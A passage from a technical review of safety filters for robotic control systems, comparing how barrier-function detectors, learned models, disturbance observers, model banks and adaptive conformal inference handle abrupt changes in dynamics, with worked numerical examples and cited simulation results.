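where t is the time since h fell below c. As long as there is no alarm, the true rate of decrease is at most αc e^(−αt). Adding up this rate over time gives a total decrease of at most c(1 − e^(−αt)), which is always less than c. The system therefore cannot leave the safe set without first setting off the alarm, whatever the cause, so the detector has no false negatives.

The margin also gives the machine time to respond. If the vehicle could measure its gap to the wall without error 50 times a second, the detector would need only one or two measurements to notice the jump. The gap would shrink by at most 2.4 cm in that time, so a vehicle resting 10 cm from the wall would remain safe. The CUSUM detector, which works with noisy readings, takes 0.42 seconds on average.

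This advantage depends on exact measurements. If each reading of the gap has an error of 7 mm, a speed computed from two readings 0.02 seconds apart has an error of about 0.5 m/s, the same noise that made the vehicle's detector slow. A longer interval τ reduces this error but increases the allowance ητ/2 and delays the alarm. The bound on the second derivative also assumes that dh/dt cannot jump. This is realistic for a drone, whose motors change its acceleration, but the vehicle's speed changes instantly, so for the vehicle the comparison can be misleading for one interval.

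After an alarm, the recovery controller uses the actuators that the attacker does not control. The proof assumes that these actuators can stop h from falling whenever it is between 0 and c. Garg and colleagues say this assumption can be relaxed to let h fall slowly during a single attack of known maximum length. For example, if the motor can counter only 0.5 m/s of a 0.6 m/s push, the vehicle loses 10 cm per second, so a 10 cm margin lasts one second.

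In the simulated attacks on one of a quadrotor's four motors, the safe set also limited the tilt to 0.3 radians, or about 17°. For tilt, the detector became active at about 15°. With the paper's parameters, it then raised an alarm if the tilt increased by more than a quarter of a degree per second. The quadrotor kept its height and stayed within the tilt limit, but three motors could not control everything at once, so the recovery controller let it spin around its vertical axis. The detector flagged some attacks immediately, some after a delay, and some not at all because they did not threaten safety.

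### What the barrier alarm leaves out

The detector can raise a false alarm because the permitted rate shrinks with the time since h fell below c, even if h has hardly changed. With c = 10 cm and α = 1 per second, the vehicle may approach the wall at no more than about 0.5 cm/s after three seconds. The barrier condition would allow 8 cm/s at a gap of 8 cm, so a safe movement can trigger the recovery controller.

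The alarm also gives no information about what has changed. Garg and colleagues need to know in advance which actuators an attacker can take over and how long an attack can last. After each alarm, the recovery controller runs for that maximum time, even if the attack ends sooner. A permanent fault has no maximum duration, so the recovery controller would have to run permanently, as in classic Simplex. The method also assumes known dynamics with a bounded disturbance, so it covers a dropped payload only if the effect stays within that bound or resembles something the vulnerable actuators could do.

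For a learning filter, missed changes matter just as much. If the push changes to 0.6 m/s away from the wall, h does not fall and the detector raises no alarm, but the filter keeps averaging measurements from before and after the change. A filter could use the barrier alarm to decide when to switch to its fallback, and a detector that monitors prediction errors, such as CUSUM, to decide when to delete data.

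### Keeping one safe command available

After a reset, the learner has almost no data, so its error band is wide. This is especially serious if the strength of the filter's commands is uncertain. Suppose the vehicle's gap changes at the rate gu + d, where u is the command and the gain g is 1 with perfect grip and lower when the wheels slip. If g is known to lie between 0.6 and 1.4, a command to drive away from the wall has at least 60% of its intended effect, and a large enough command passes the worst-case test. If g could lie between −0.2 and 2.2, the same command might drive the vehicle toward the wall, so increasing it does not help.

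Lederer, Begzadić and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Barrier-Constrained Control of Uncertain Systems via Event-triggered Learning*, turn this into a condition that the filter can check. At the current state, the estimated gain must be larger than its error band:

μ_g(x) > βσ_g(x)

Castañeda, Choi and colleagues had earlier derived a version of this condition for machines with several motors, in *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (2022). It holds when at least one combination of commands has an estimated effect on h that is larger than the uncertainty about that effect. With a single motor, the two conditions are the same.

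Ordinary operation does not necessarily keep the condition true. A car that rarely brakes on an open road may know too little about its brakes when it catches up with another car. Both methods therefore monitor the condition continuously. When it is close to failing, they apply a command in the safe direction, such as a short braking manoeuvre, and add the result to the model. The command has to be large enough to be informative. If s_g and s_f are the standard deviations of the gain and the push before any data, and s is that of the noise, then a single measurement with command u reduces the variance of the gain to

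σ_g² = s_g² (s_f² + s²) / (s_f² + s² + u²s_g²)

With u = 0, the variance stays the same.

Both papers test their method on a simulated car with a target speed of 24 m/s behind another car travelling at 14 m/s. The required distance in metres is 1.8 times the speed in metres per second. In the test by Castañeda and colleagues, the car started 100 m behind with a rough model and no data, and it always kept the required distance. Without the additional braking measurements, the filter ran out of permitted commands and the car came too close. The method's disadvantage is that the car sometimes brakes when the road ahead is still clear. It did not need the extra measurements when it had good data from the start.

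In Lederer and colleagues' simulation, 116 measurements were enough to keep the car safe. A version that updated its model at regular intervals, without choosing informative commands, ran out of permitted commands after about six seconds. Lederer and colleagues also extend their proof to a computer that can change the command only at fixed times. In that setting, with 100 updates a second, the car keeps a clearly larger distance.

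Neither method would detect an abrupt change. The condition depends on σ_g, which does not grow when new data contradict the model, and on μ_g, which changes slowly when the model contains many old measurements. If the motor suddenly runs in reverse, the filter still assigns high confidence to a direction that used to be safe but now leads into the wall. Both methods need a separate alarm and a reset.

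### Can the proof start again after a reset?

Both proofs assume fixed dynamics and a suitable starting point, but they do not require that the starting point be the beginning of the machine's life. After a reset, the same argument applies again if four things are true:

- The system is still in the safe set.
- All measurements that the model keeps come from the new regime.
- The gain condition already holds with those measurements and the designer's prior knowledge.
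- The dynamics then stay fixed until the next reset.

Whether the system is still in the safe set depends on the safety margin and the detection delay, and neither paper addresses this. To remove all measurements from before the jump, the filter can delete everything recorded before the alarm, including useful data recorded between the jump and the alarm.

The gain condition holds immediately if the designer knows the gain well enough for every possible regime. Otherwise the fallback controller has to collect the first data. Lederer and colleagues suggest this for startup, with a controller that is safe near the starting state. A fallback that only stops the vehicle would not work, because it provides no information about the gain.

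Collecting these data can take longer than detecting the change. Suppose that before any data are collected, the standard deviation is 0.5 for the gain and 1 m/s for the push, and that β is 3. If the true gain is 0.5, its standard deviation has to fall below 0.083 before the condition is certain to hold. Achieving this with a single measurement would require a command of about 13 m/s. If the vehicle alternates between driving towards the wall and away from it at 1 m/s, it needs about 35 measurements, or 0.7 seconds. At 0.2 m/s it needs 17.5 seconds. The test at 1 m/s takes more room, so the vehicle may first have to move away from the wall while the strength of its motor is still unknown, and the fallback must be able to do this in every regime.

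Each restart also weakens the probabilistic guarantee. The theorem of Castañeda and colleagues covers all later updates with probability 1 − δ, so after k resets the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − (k + 1)δ. Lederer and colleagues guarantee 1 − δ only for each interval between two updates. With δ = 0.01 and 116 measurements, as in their simulation, no guarantee remains for the whole run. Lederer and colleagues recommend a smaller δ for a limited run, or one that shrinks with every update. A system that resets has to divide δ in the same way across all the regimes it may encounter.

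### Checking the way back before every step

A fallback is more useful if the filter checks in advance that the fallback can still take over. Goodall and Belardinelli do this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*. Before the system carries out a command from a learning agent, a GP predicts the result of that command followed by several steps under the fallback controller. Each prediction is an ellipsoid of probable states, which is larger where the model has little data. The system carries out the command if all the ellipsoids lie inside the safe set and the last one lies inside a smaller set that the system is known never to leave under the fallback. Otherwise, the fallback takes over immediately.

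Every check allows a small probability of error, and these probabilities add up. For a simulated hopping robot with 1,000 steps per run and a permitted error of 0.0001 per step, a run is guaranteed to stay safe with a probability of at least 90%. The actual results were better than the guarantee, as the trained, shielded agents violated no safety constraint in any of the ten test environments, averaged over five training runs each. For the hopping robot, however, the fallback took over at every step, so the robot stayed upright but never used what it had learned. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the quality of the fallback and the small size of the set in which they could verify it.

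They also report temporary safety violations early in training, when the GP's error band was not yet reliable. An abrupt change makes the band unreliable again, and this time it is too narrow because the model was trained on a great deal of data from the old dynamics. The controller can then approve a command because the model predicts that the fallback will return the system to safety, although this was true only under the old dynamics.

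A reset would make the band wide again, so the shield would reject most commands and leave the fallback in control while the GP learns. But the fallback is a linear controller that Goodall and Belardinelli designed for the dynamics of one regime, and the safe set in which it keeps the system depends on the same dynamics. After a jump, neither is guaranteed to be valid. The shield therefore needs a fallback that works in every regime, as Event-Triggered SafeOpt also assumes, and a safe set for that fallback that is valid in every regime. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest computing or improving the fallback while the system runs, but after a jump this would have to wait for data from the new regime.

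## Can a safety filter stay safe without waiting for an alarm?

With a fallback controller, the vehicle stays unprotected until an alarm comes, which takes 0.42 seconds on average. Some safety filters need no alarm because they correct their model at every step and use the corrected model immediately. Adaptive filters correct a few physical constants, disturbance observers correct one number that represents the model's whole error, and multiple-model filters select again from a list of complete models. An abrupt change still makes the model wrong for a while, but an observer or a multiple-model filter can recover much faster than a detector can raise an alarm.

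### Adaptive control barrier functions

Taylor and Ames (2019), in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, consider machines whose dynamics are known except for a few constants, such as a car's friction coefficients. Their filter works with estimates of these constants and changes the estimates continuously. The proof tracks a quantity that combines the distance from the edge with the error of the estimate. For the vehicle, with unknown push d and estimate d̂, it is

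H = h − (d − d̂)²/(2Γ)

where Γ, the adaptation gain, sets how fast the estimate changes. Nobody can calculate H, because it contains the unknown push, but a proof can still show that it never falls. If H starts at zero or above and never falls, h is always at least (d − d̂)²/(2Γ), so the vehicle never touches the wall.

Let r be the rate at which the push changes and r̂ the rate at which the estimate changes. Since dh/dt = u + d,

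dH/dt = u + d + (d − d̂)(r̂ − r)/Γ

Taylor and Ames assume the push is constant, so r = 0. Their update rule gives r̂ = −Γ for the vehicle, and the unknown push then cancels, leaving dH/dt = u + d̂. Both terms are available to the filter, so it only has to enforce u + d̂ ≥ 0.

Under this rule, the estimate falls at a constant rate regardless of the measured push, so the filter guards against an ever stronger push towards the wall. In their cruise-control example, Taylor and Ames make the barrier function constant except near the edge, so the estimates change only there.

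When the push jumps, r is no longer zero and H drops at once. If the estimate was exact before the jump, a jump of 0.6 m/s lowers H by 0.36/(2Γ), which is 18 cm for Γ = 1 m/s². A vehicle 10 cm from the wall then has an H of −8 cm, and the proof no longer applies. With Γ = 1.8 m/s², H drops by exactly 10 cm, to zero. The vehicle slides to the wall, just touches it after a third of a second, and moves away.

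A jump therefore has the same effect as restarting with a wrong estimate. Lopez and Slotine (2022), in *Unmatched Control Barrier Functions*, point out that the estimate must adapt faster when the system starts closer to the edge. Starting 1 cm from the edge, the vehicle would need Γ = 18 m/s². With that value, the estimate would reach −9 m/s within half a second during normal running near the wall, and the filter would drive the vehicle away at 9 m/s for no reason.

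The condition is also strict, because it forbids any motion that the estimate predicts would bring the system closer to the edge. Taylor and Ames show that the usual −αh term cannot simply replace the zero. In their counterexample, a system that should stay between −1 and 1 enters a cycle that repeatedly leaves this range.

### Parameter sets that only shrink

The robust adaptive CBF of Lopez and colleagues does allow an approach. For the vehicle it requires

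u + d̂ ≥ −α(h − ϑ²/(2Γ))

where ϑ is the largest possible error of the estimate. To reduce ϑ, the method uses set-membership identification, the technique described earlier that can only shrink the set of possible parameter values.

Their aircraft simulation shows how quickly such a set can become too small to contain the true value after a jump. The designer knows only that the damping of the pitching motion lies between 0.1 and 0.8, and the true value is 0.2. During a half loop, the measurements narrow this range by 63%, and the aircraft can use 97.9% of its permitted pitch rate. A range that narrow cannot extend above 0.46 if it contains 0.2. If damage then raised the damping to 0.6, the new value would lie within the designer's original range but outside the learned one.

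*High Order Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (Cohen and Belta, 2022) extends the approach to machines whose commands act through acceleration. The method stores selected measurements, and the paper proves that the estimation error never exceeds a bound that shrinks exponentially while the stored data are informative. This bound cannot grow either, so after a jump it may be far below the true error. *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty* (Cohen, Belta and Tron, 2022) also allows unknown constants in the effect of the commands, and again shrinks the set of possible values step by step.

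*Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions and Triggered Batch Least-Squares Identifier* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) updates its estimate only when h falls to a preset alarm value. With exact measurements and constant parameters, it needs no more updates than there are unknown parameters. Each update uses all data since the start of the run. If the push jumps after a minute and h reaches the alarm value 0.1 seconds later, the paper's formula gives the new push less than 0.001% of the weight in the updated estimate.

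Recent work still assumes constant parameters. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) calls the assumption standard and gives a robot arm's payload and the crosswind on a drone as examples of such parameters, although both can change suddenly. It suggests treating slow variation as a small disturbance and leaves a proper extension to varying parameters for future work.

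A filter can use an error bound that holds after any jump within the designer's original range, but learning then brings no benefit. In Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Singularly Perturbed Systems*, the safety margin is proportional to a bound on the estimation error. If the parameter never exceeds θ_max in size, an error bound of 2θ_max always holds, because the estimate and the true value may lie at opposite ends of the range. For the vehicle, this bound is 1.2 m/s. With an estimate of zero, the vehicle would rest 1.2 m from the wall, twice as far as under the worst-case filter, which uses no estimate.

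AL-Sunni and colleagues describe two extensions that allow the parameters to vary. Pati and Yong (2025) narrow the set of possible values while the parameters change, and Diget, Kim and Sloth (2026) assume a limit on the variation. If such a limit is loose enough to allow jumps, the result is again the worst-case filter, as with TVSafeOpt.

*Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (Autenrieb, Fisher and Annaswamy, 2026) uses a margin that can grow again. The filter keeps a reference model, a simulated version of the machine, inside the safe set, and an adaptive controller makes the real machine follow it. The margin depends on the gap between the two, so it widens when a jump pushes the machine off course, though only after the machine has moved. The band of a Gaussian process does not widen in response to such a deviation.

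### Disturbance observers

A disturbance observer does not try to find out which constant has changed. It estimates the total effect of everything the model leaves out on dh/dt, which for the vehicle is the push d. The observer of Alan, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Disturbance Observers for Robust Safety-critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, compares h with a running prediction of h and corrects the estimate so that

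rate of change of d̂ = k(d − d̂)

The gain k determines the speed. If the disturbance changes at a rate of at most L, the error after a time t is at most

(|e₀| − L/k) e^(−kt) + L/k

where e₀ is the initial error. The exponential part fades, and a larger k makes it fade faster and also reduces the remainder L/k.

A jump has no finite rate of change, so it breaks the assumption behind this bound. But in the exact expression for the error, from which Alan and colleagues derive the bound, a jump of size Δ adds an error of Δe^(−kt), where t is now the time since the jump. The bound therefore fails briefly, then holds again without a reset.

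Their safety theorem also shows how much distance this costs. A filter whose margin covers only the remainder L/k is safe if k is larger than α and the system starts with

h ≥ (|e₀| − L/k)/(k − α)

If the push is constant apart from the jump, L is zero, and the vehicle needs a distance of Δ/(k − α) when the jump comes. The table gives this distance for a jump of 0.6 m/s. It also gives the noise in the estimate if the observer uses the vehicle's 50 noisy readings per second.

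| Observer gain k (per second) | Distance needed for the jump | Noise in the estimate (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 cm | 0.07 m/s |
| 5 | 15 cm | 0.11 m/s |
| 10 | 7 cm | 0.16 m/s |
| 33 | 2 cm | 0.28 m/s |

The noise at k = 33 is large, but its direction changes many times a second, and the vehicle's motion averages most of it out. The gap to the wall has a standard deviation of only about 5 cm. If the filter's margin keeps the vehicle 27 cm from the wall on average, the probability of touching the wall within an hour is below 1%, even if the push jumps by 0.6 m/s in that time. With an alarm, the vehicle had to rest 37 cm from the wall to keep the chance of a late alarm at 1%.

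The observer does so well because the vehicle is simple. Its sensors measure the push at every step, whatever the vehicle is doing, and its motor follows a rapidly fluctuating command without delay. Alan and colleagues warn that a large gain can make a system unstable if its commands take effect late. With a gain of k = 33, a delay of 0.05 seconds that the observer does not account for would make the vehicle swing back and forth more and more widely. With k = 10, the vehicle would stay stable for delays of up to about 0.13 seconds.

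In their simulation, a truck followed a car at 20 m/s on a road whose slope varied between 10° up and 10° down. The observer started with a large error, 10 m/s, in its estimate of how the slope affects h. With a margin that covered only the long-run error, the truck violated the required distance when it started at the edge of the safe set, but stayed safe when it started about 11 m inside. A margin large enough for the initial error also kept it safe, but unnecessarily far from the car.

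Other observer designs make similar assumptions. Wang and Xu (2022), in *Disturbance Observer-based Robust Control Barrier Functions*, require known limits on the disturbance and on its rate of change. In their proof, they subtract the squared estimation error from a multiple of h, much as Taylor and Ames do, so a jump reduces this quantity in the same way. They also show that a modified filter still provides input-to-state safety without a known limit on the rate. *Disturbance Observer-Parameterized Control Barrier Function with Adaptive Safety Bounds* (2024) assumes a slowly varying disturbance.

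### L1 adaptive control

L1 adaptive control, a related method, combines a predictor with a very fast estimation rule. *Adaptive Robust Quadratic Programs using Control Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Zhao, Mao and colleagues, 2020) adapts one such rule for a safety filter. At the end of each short interval of length T, the rule calculates the constant disturbance that would have caused the prediction error and uses that value for the next interval. The bound on the estimation error is large during the first interval, when no data exist, and roughly proportional to T afterwards. In a cruise-control simulation, the bound was 2.98 m/s² for T = 10 milliseconds and 0.298 m/s² for T = 1 millisecond.

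The bound assumes a limited rate of change, so it fails briefly after a jump. If the push jumps in the middle of an interval, the next estimate mixes the old push with the new one, and the estimate after that is correct. With T = 1 millisecond, the estimate is wrong for at most two milliseconds, during which a push of 0.6 m/s moves the vehicle by about a millimetre.

Reacting this quickly requires extremely accurate measurements. If each reading of the gap is off by 7 mm, a speed calculated from two readings one millisecond apart has an error of about 10 m/s. Zhao and colleagues assume that the filter knows the state exactly. In their simulation, the following car always kept the required distance, but the disturbance, though fast at ten oscillations a second, had no jumps.

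A single number also cannot describe a change in how the commands act. If the vehicle's motor starts to run in reverse, a command to drive away from the wall at speed u moves the vehicle towards it, and the observer attributes this to a push of −2u. The filter responds with a stronger command to drive away, which makes the vehicle hit the wall faster. If the wheels instead lose half their grip, the same response is weaker than intended, but the vehicle still recovers.

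### A bank of candidate models

A filter that compares complete models can include such faults. The idea of controlling a machine with a fixed set of models dates back at least to Narendra and Balakrishnan's work in the 1990s. AL-Sunni and colleagues apply it to safety filters in LBA-CBF, short for Look-Back Adaptive Control Barrier Functions. The designer prepares a bank of models, for instance every combination of several wind strengths and payloads. The models may depend on the unknown parameters in any way, including through the effect of the commands. The filter repeats four steps, typically 50 times a second:

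1. Each model predicts the current state from the previous state and command. The squared difference from the measured state is its error.
2. The filter adds up each model's errors over the last W steps.
3. It keeps every model whose total is within a tolerance η of the lowest total.
4. It chooses the command closest to the desired one that satisfies the barrier condition for every model it has kept.

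With η = 0, the filter uses only the best-fitting model, while with a very large η it keeps the whole bank and becomes a worst-case filter. The tolerance η therefore acts much like the width of an error band. W sets the memory length.

Suppose the vehicle's bank contains pushes from −0.6 to 0.6 m/s in steps of 0.1, W is 5, and the filter scores the models by their errors in speed. A tolerance of 0.45 keeps the pushes within about 0.3 m/s of the average of the last five readings, and the vehicle rests about 30 cm from the wall. After the jump, each new reading moves this average by 0.12 m/s. The filter keeps the correct model after three readings, or 0.06 seconds, by which time the vehicle has lost about 3 cm. With a window of 50 readings and the same width of range around the average, the filter would take half a second to keep the correct model, and the vehicle would lose about 17 cm.

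### What the LBA-CBF theorem requires

AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that the system never leaves the safe set if five conditions hold:

- The system starts in the safe set. If the command affects h only after several steps, it must also satisfy the intermediate barrier conditions for those steps.
- At every step, the bank contains a cautious model, one whose barrier value is no higher than the true one, whatever the command.
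- The tolerance is always large enough to keep this model.
- At every step, some available command satisfies the barrier condition for all the models that the filter has kept.
- A change in the dynamics does not by itself make an intermediate barrier condition fail.

The chosen command satisfies the barrier condition for the cautious model. The true barrier value is at least as high as the cautious model's, so the command also satisfies the true condition. Repeating this argument at every step proves that the system stays safe for the whole run.

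The bank need not contain the true dynamics, but the "whatever the command" requirement is hard to meet when the effect of the commands is uncertain. Suppose the vehicle's wheels deliver 80% of the commanded speed. A model in which they deliver 60% underestimates the vehicle's speed both away from the wall, which is safe, and towards it, which is not. To be cautious in both directions, the model must also include a push towards the wall, and 0.2 m/s is enough for commands of up to 1 m/s.

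The tolerance, η, is the weakest part of the method. The filter cannot identify the cautious model, so it cannot calculate the tolerance needed to keep it. AL-Sunni and colleagues acknowledge this and choose η by experiment. The only value they can guarantee to be large enough keeps every model in the bank.

A jump makes this difficulty unavoidable. At the moment of the jump, all W readings come from the old dynamics, so the model that is now correct fits them badly. In the example with 13 pushes, the filter would need a tolerance of about 1.8 to keep the model with −0.6 m/s at that moment. By symmetry, it would then keep the whole bank, and the vehicle would rest 60 cm from the wall. At 30 cm, the vehicle survives the jump on average because of its distance from the wall and the short window, but the theorem does not cover this case.

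Keeping more models can also leave the filter without any permitted command. Suppose the vehicle is 10 cm from the wall, the push may be −0.6 m/s, and the motor may be running in reverse. The model with a normal motor requires a command of at least 0.5 m/s and the model with a reversed motor requires one of at most −0.5 m/s, so no command satisfies both.

### A simulated flight through changing wind

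AL-Sunni and colleagues tested LBA-CBF on a simulated quadrotor that had to descend through five gates, each a gap of 0.84 m between round obstacles. The wind reversed direction instantly at three heights, and an unknown payload made the quadrotor 30% heavier. The ordinary controller steered straight for the goal, so the safety filter alone had to avoid the obstacles. The bank had 11,341 models, and the window covered five steps, or 0.1 seconds. None of the models contained the exact wind, drag or payload.

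Each method flew from the same 26 random starting points. One of them, called the oracle, knew the true parameters at every step.

| Method | Safe runs | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LBA-CBF, with any of three tolerances | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Robust adaptive CBF of Cohen and Belta | 88% | 100% | 88% |
| L1 adaptive control with a CBF | 69% | 92% | 62% |
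| Disturbance observer of Wang and Xu | 62% | 100% | 62% |
| Robust CBF | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| CBF with a fixed model | 46% | 0% | 0% |

The robust filter was safe only because it made the quadrotor climb out of the test area within 0.35 seconds, and the quadrotor did not return. The robust adaptive CBF of Cohen and Belta kept a wide margin from the obstacles and corrected the ordinary controller about nine times as much as LBA-CBF did, but it collided in three of the 26 runs. If it were as safe as LBA-CBF, there would be a one in eight chance that all three collisions happened with it, so this difference may be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the ten collisions with the disturbance observer.

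Before every collision that AL-Sunni and colleagues observed with an adaptive method, the filter had no permitted commands left near an obstacle, and the software passed on the ordinary controller's command unchanged. That command led straight towards the goal, regardless of obstacles. A better fallback might have prevented some of these collisions, so the results do not show that observers adapt too slowly.

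The adaptive methods also had a harder task because they represented every error as an additional force, although the payload changed how strongly the quadrotor responded to its motors. LBA-CBF included the payload in its bank. A separate test suggests that this mattered, because a small bank without the payload had persistently high prediction errors. Adding the payload reduced them, while further parameters made little difference with windows of five steps or more. AL-Sunni and colleagues present the comparison between LBA-CBF and the adaptive methods as one of complete designs, and it does not isolate the benefit of looking back over recent errors.

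Success rates did not clearly differ among the three tolerances, but larger tolerances left more distance from the obstacles. On the original and randomly altered courses, the median closest approach was 16.7 cm with η = 0, 21.0 cm with η = 0.01 and 26.7 cm with η = 0.05. Even the filters with the two larger tolerances kept only tens of models at a time, far from the full-bank version whose safety the theorem can guarantee.

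### Tests on a small quadrotor and a model car

The hardware tests used η = 0 throughout, which keeps only the best-fitting model. AL-Sunni and colleagues chose this setting to isolate the effect of adaptation and to save computing time, but it also removes the protection against choosing the wrong model. With η = 0, the vehicle at the wall would have no error band, and noise would regularly push it into the wall.

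In tests on a Crazyflie 2.1, a palm-sized quadrotor, LBA-CBF used a bank of 250,000 possible forces and a window of three steps, or 0.06 seconds. When a fan blew the quadrotor towards a round obstacle, it crashed after about eight seconds with a fixed model, while LBA-CBF kept it safe for more than twice as long. In eight flights past the obstacle, LBA-CBF never violated the safety limit, and the fixed model violated it six times.

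In the most relevant test for an abrupt change, the quadrotor carried a weight swinging on a rope. LBA-CBF kept the quadrotor safe while the weight swung and after the experimenters cut the rope in flight. The fixed model had already violated the limit with the weight attached, so the experimenters could not run the rope-cutting test on it. Cutting the rope also removed a disturbance, and that is probably easier to handle than a sudden push towards the obstacle.

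The other machine was an F1TENTH, a small racing car. LBA-CBF picked the best-fitting model from a bank of 10,000 tyre models and supplied it to a controller that plans 20 steps ahead under a barrier condition. The car completed six laps on slippery plastic tyres and five on rubber ones. With a fixed model, it crashed on both. This shows that one bank can handle very different levels of grip. But the car had the same tyres throughout each run, so the filter never had to respond to a sudden loss of grip at speed.

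## What do long-run error-rate guarantees say about the moments after a change?

The filters described so far aim to keep the system safe at every moment, which requires some limit on what a change can do. Conformal methods, which several recent safety filters rely on, limit only how often a model's predictions miss in the long run, but they can do so for any sequence of data, including one with abrupt changes. This limit does not control when the misses occur, and they tend to cluster right after an abrupt change.

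### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put an interval around its next prediction. Suppose the vehicle has recorded the sizes of its last 999 prediction errors, called scores, and the allowed miss rate δ is 1%. The threshold is then the 990th smallest score, and the method predicts that the next error will be no larger. If the old and new data are exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally likely, the next score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so it exceeds the threshold at most 1% of the time. With n scores, the threshold is the ⌈(1 − δ)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up.

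This argument doesn't require a kernel, a norm bound or a particular type of noise, so it avoids the conditions of the GP theorem that are hardest to check. But it does assume exchangeability, which a jump destroys. With noise of 0.5 m/s, the vehicle's threshold is about 1.3 m/s, and after the jump about 8% of its readings fall outside the interval instead of 1%. The first of these comes after 12 readings on average, but a vehicle 10 cm from the wall hits the wall after nine. The interval also has to cover the noise in the next reading, so it would be wider as an error band than the worst-case filter's 0.6 m/s.

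Conformal filters therefore suit systems with accurate sensors. If the vehicle's noise were only 0.05 m/s, the threshold would be 0.13 m/s, and almost every reading after the jump would fall outside the interval until it widened.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference (ACI) in 2021 for data whose distribution changes over time. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, restate its update rule:

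δ_{t+1} = δ_t + γ(δ − e_t)

Here δ is the target miss rate, e_t is 1 if the prediction at step t missed and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size (not the information gain). At each step, the method sets its threshold so that a share δ_t of the past scores lies above it. A miss lowers δ_t and widens the next interval, while a correct prediction raises δ_t slightly and narrows it. The interval covers every possible value if δ_t falls below zero and is empty if δ_t rises above one.

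The proof takes two steps. Adding up the updates over T steps and rearranging gives

(e₁ + … + e_T)/T − δ = (δ₁ − δ_{T+1}) / (γT)

The left side is the difference between the actual miss rate and the target. On the right, δ_t can never go far outside the range from zero to one. When it is below zero, the interval covers everything and cannot miss, so δ_t rises. When it is above one, the interval is empty and always misses, so δ_t falls. The numerator therefore stays bounded, and the difference tends to zero as T grows. This holds for any data, so the average miss rate approaches the target even if the dynamics jump repeatedly.

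Such a general guarantee is also easy to satisfy in useless ways. A method can ignore the data and still miss exactly 1% of the time by repeatedly giving 99 intervals that cover everything and then one that is empty. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, point out that bounds on regret exclude such strategies, but those bounds also apply to the run as a whole, not specifically to the moments after a jump.

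### A hundred misses in two seconds

A target error rate of 1% over 10,000 steps allows 100 misses. At 50 steps a second, the run lasts 200 seconds, and all 100 misses could occur in the two seconds after a jump in the dynamics.

ACI can produce exactly this pattern. Suppose the step size is 0.01, δ_t starts at 0.01, and the model is still improving, so that each error is smaller than all earlier ones. Then no prediction misses for 9,900 steps, and δ_t climbs by 0.0001 per step until it reaches 1. The interval is then as narrow as the smallest errors so far. When the push jumps, every prediction misses, and each miss lowers δ_t by 0.0099. After 100 misses, δ_t is back at 0.01. The miss rate for the whole run is 1%, as the theorem guarantees, even though the vehicle hit the wall near the beginning of those two seconds.

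This is an extreme case. If the errors had settled into steady noise, δ_t would typically be near 0.01 when the push jumped. The first miss would lower it to about 0.0001, widening the interval to the largest recorded error, which would now be the new one of about 0.6 m/s. A second miss would make the interval cover everything. The filter would have a cautious enough bound after one or two readings, and a vehicle 13 cm from the wall would avoid hitting it. ACI can therefore react very quickly to a large, clear error, but its theorem does not guarantee that it will.

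For a run of limited length, the theorem allows the miss rate to differ from the target by up to

(max(δ₁, 1 − δ₁) + γ) / (γT)

With the same settings, this is 1 percentage point over 10,000 steps, so the theorem permits 200 misses. Over the first 100 steps of a run it is 100 percentage points, so the guarantee would hold even if every step were a miss.

A larger step size shortens the longest possible run of misses. Since δ_t never rises much above 1 and each miss lowers it by almost γ, only about 1/γ misses can occur in a row. With γ = 0.1, the longest possible run is 11 misses, or 0.22 seconds. But in normal operation, every chance miss now makes the interval cover everything for about a second, so the vehicle would have no usable bound about 60% of the time even if the dynamics never changed.

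### Misses and safety violations

A miss is a prediction error larger than the threshold, and a violation is a state outside the safe set. A sudden push away from the wall causes misses but no violation. In the earlier example of the car on ice, the model may correctly predict a collision that the controller cannot prevent, which is a violation without a miss.

A filter can link the violation rate to the miss rate by allowing a command only if the predicted h at the next step is at least the threshold. If h then turns out to be negative, the prediction was wrong by more than the threshold, so every violation is also a miss, and the violation rate cannot exceed the miss rate. Wu and colleagues prove their bound on violations this way.

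The proof requires at least one command to pass the test at every step. This condition is most likely to fail just after a jump, when the misses have pushed the threshold to its maximum. Wu and colleagues rely on a recovery policy, such as emergency braking or hovering, that satisfies the constraints under the worst uncertainty. After an abrupt change, this policy has to meet the same conditions as any other fallback controller.

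### Reacting to the severity of a violation

Standard ACI responds to a slight violation and a catastrophic one with the same correction. Wu and colleagues replace e_t in the update rule with

e_t (1 + w c_t)

where c_t is the cost of the violation, between 0 and 1, and w is a weight that the designer chooses. A harmless miss lowers δ_t as before, and a miss that leads to a violation lowers it further in proportion to the cost. In the long run, violations occur in at most a share δ of all steps, and the average cost per step is at most δ/w.

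The method was tested on four simulated systems whose objectives were designed to reward leaving the safe set. The violation rates below are for a car in a valley that had to move as fast as possible, with w = 100 and 10,000 steps per run.

| Target rate δ | Standard ACI | Cost-aware ACI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.4% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

The car achieved somewhat less of its objective in return. Wu and colleagues also show a stretch after an oscillator's dynamics changed in which standard ACI led to ten violations, compared with one for their method.

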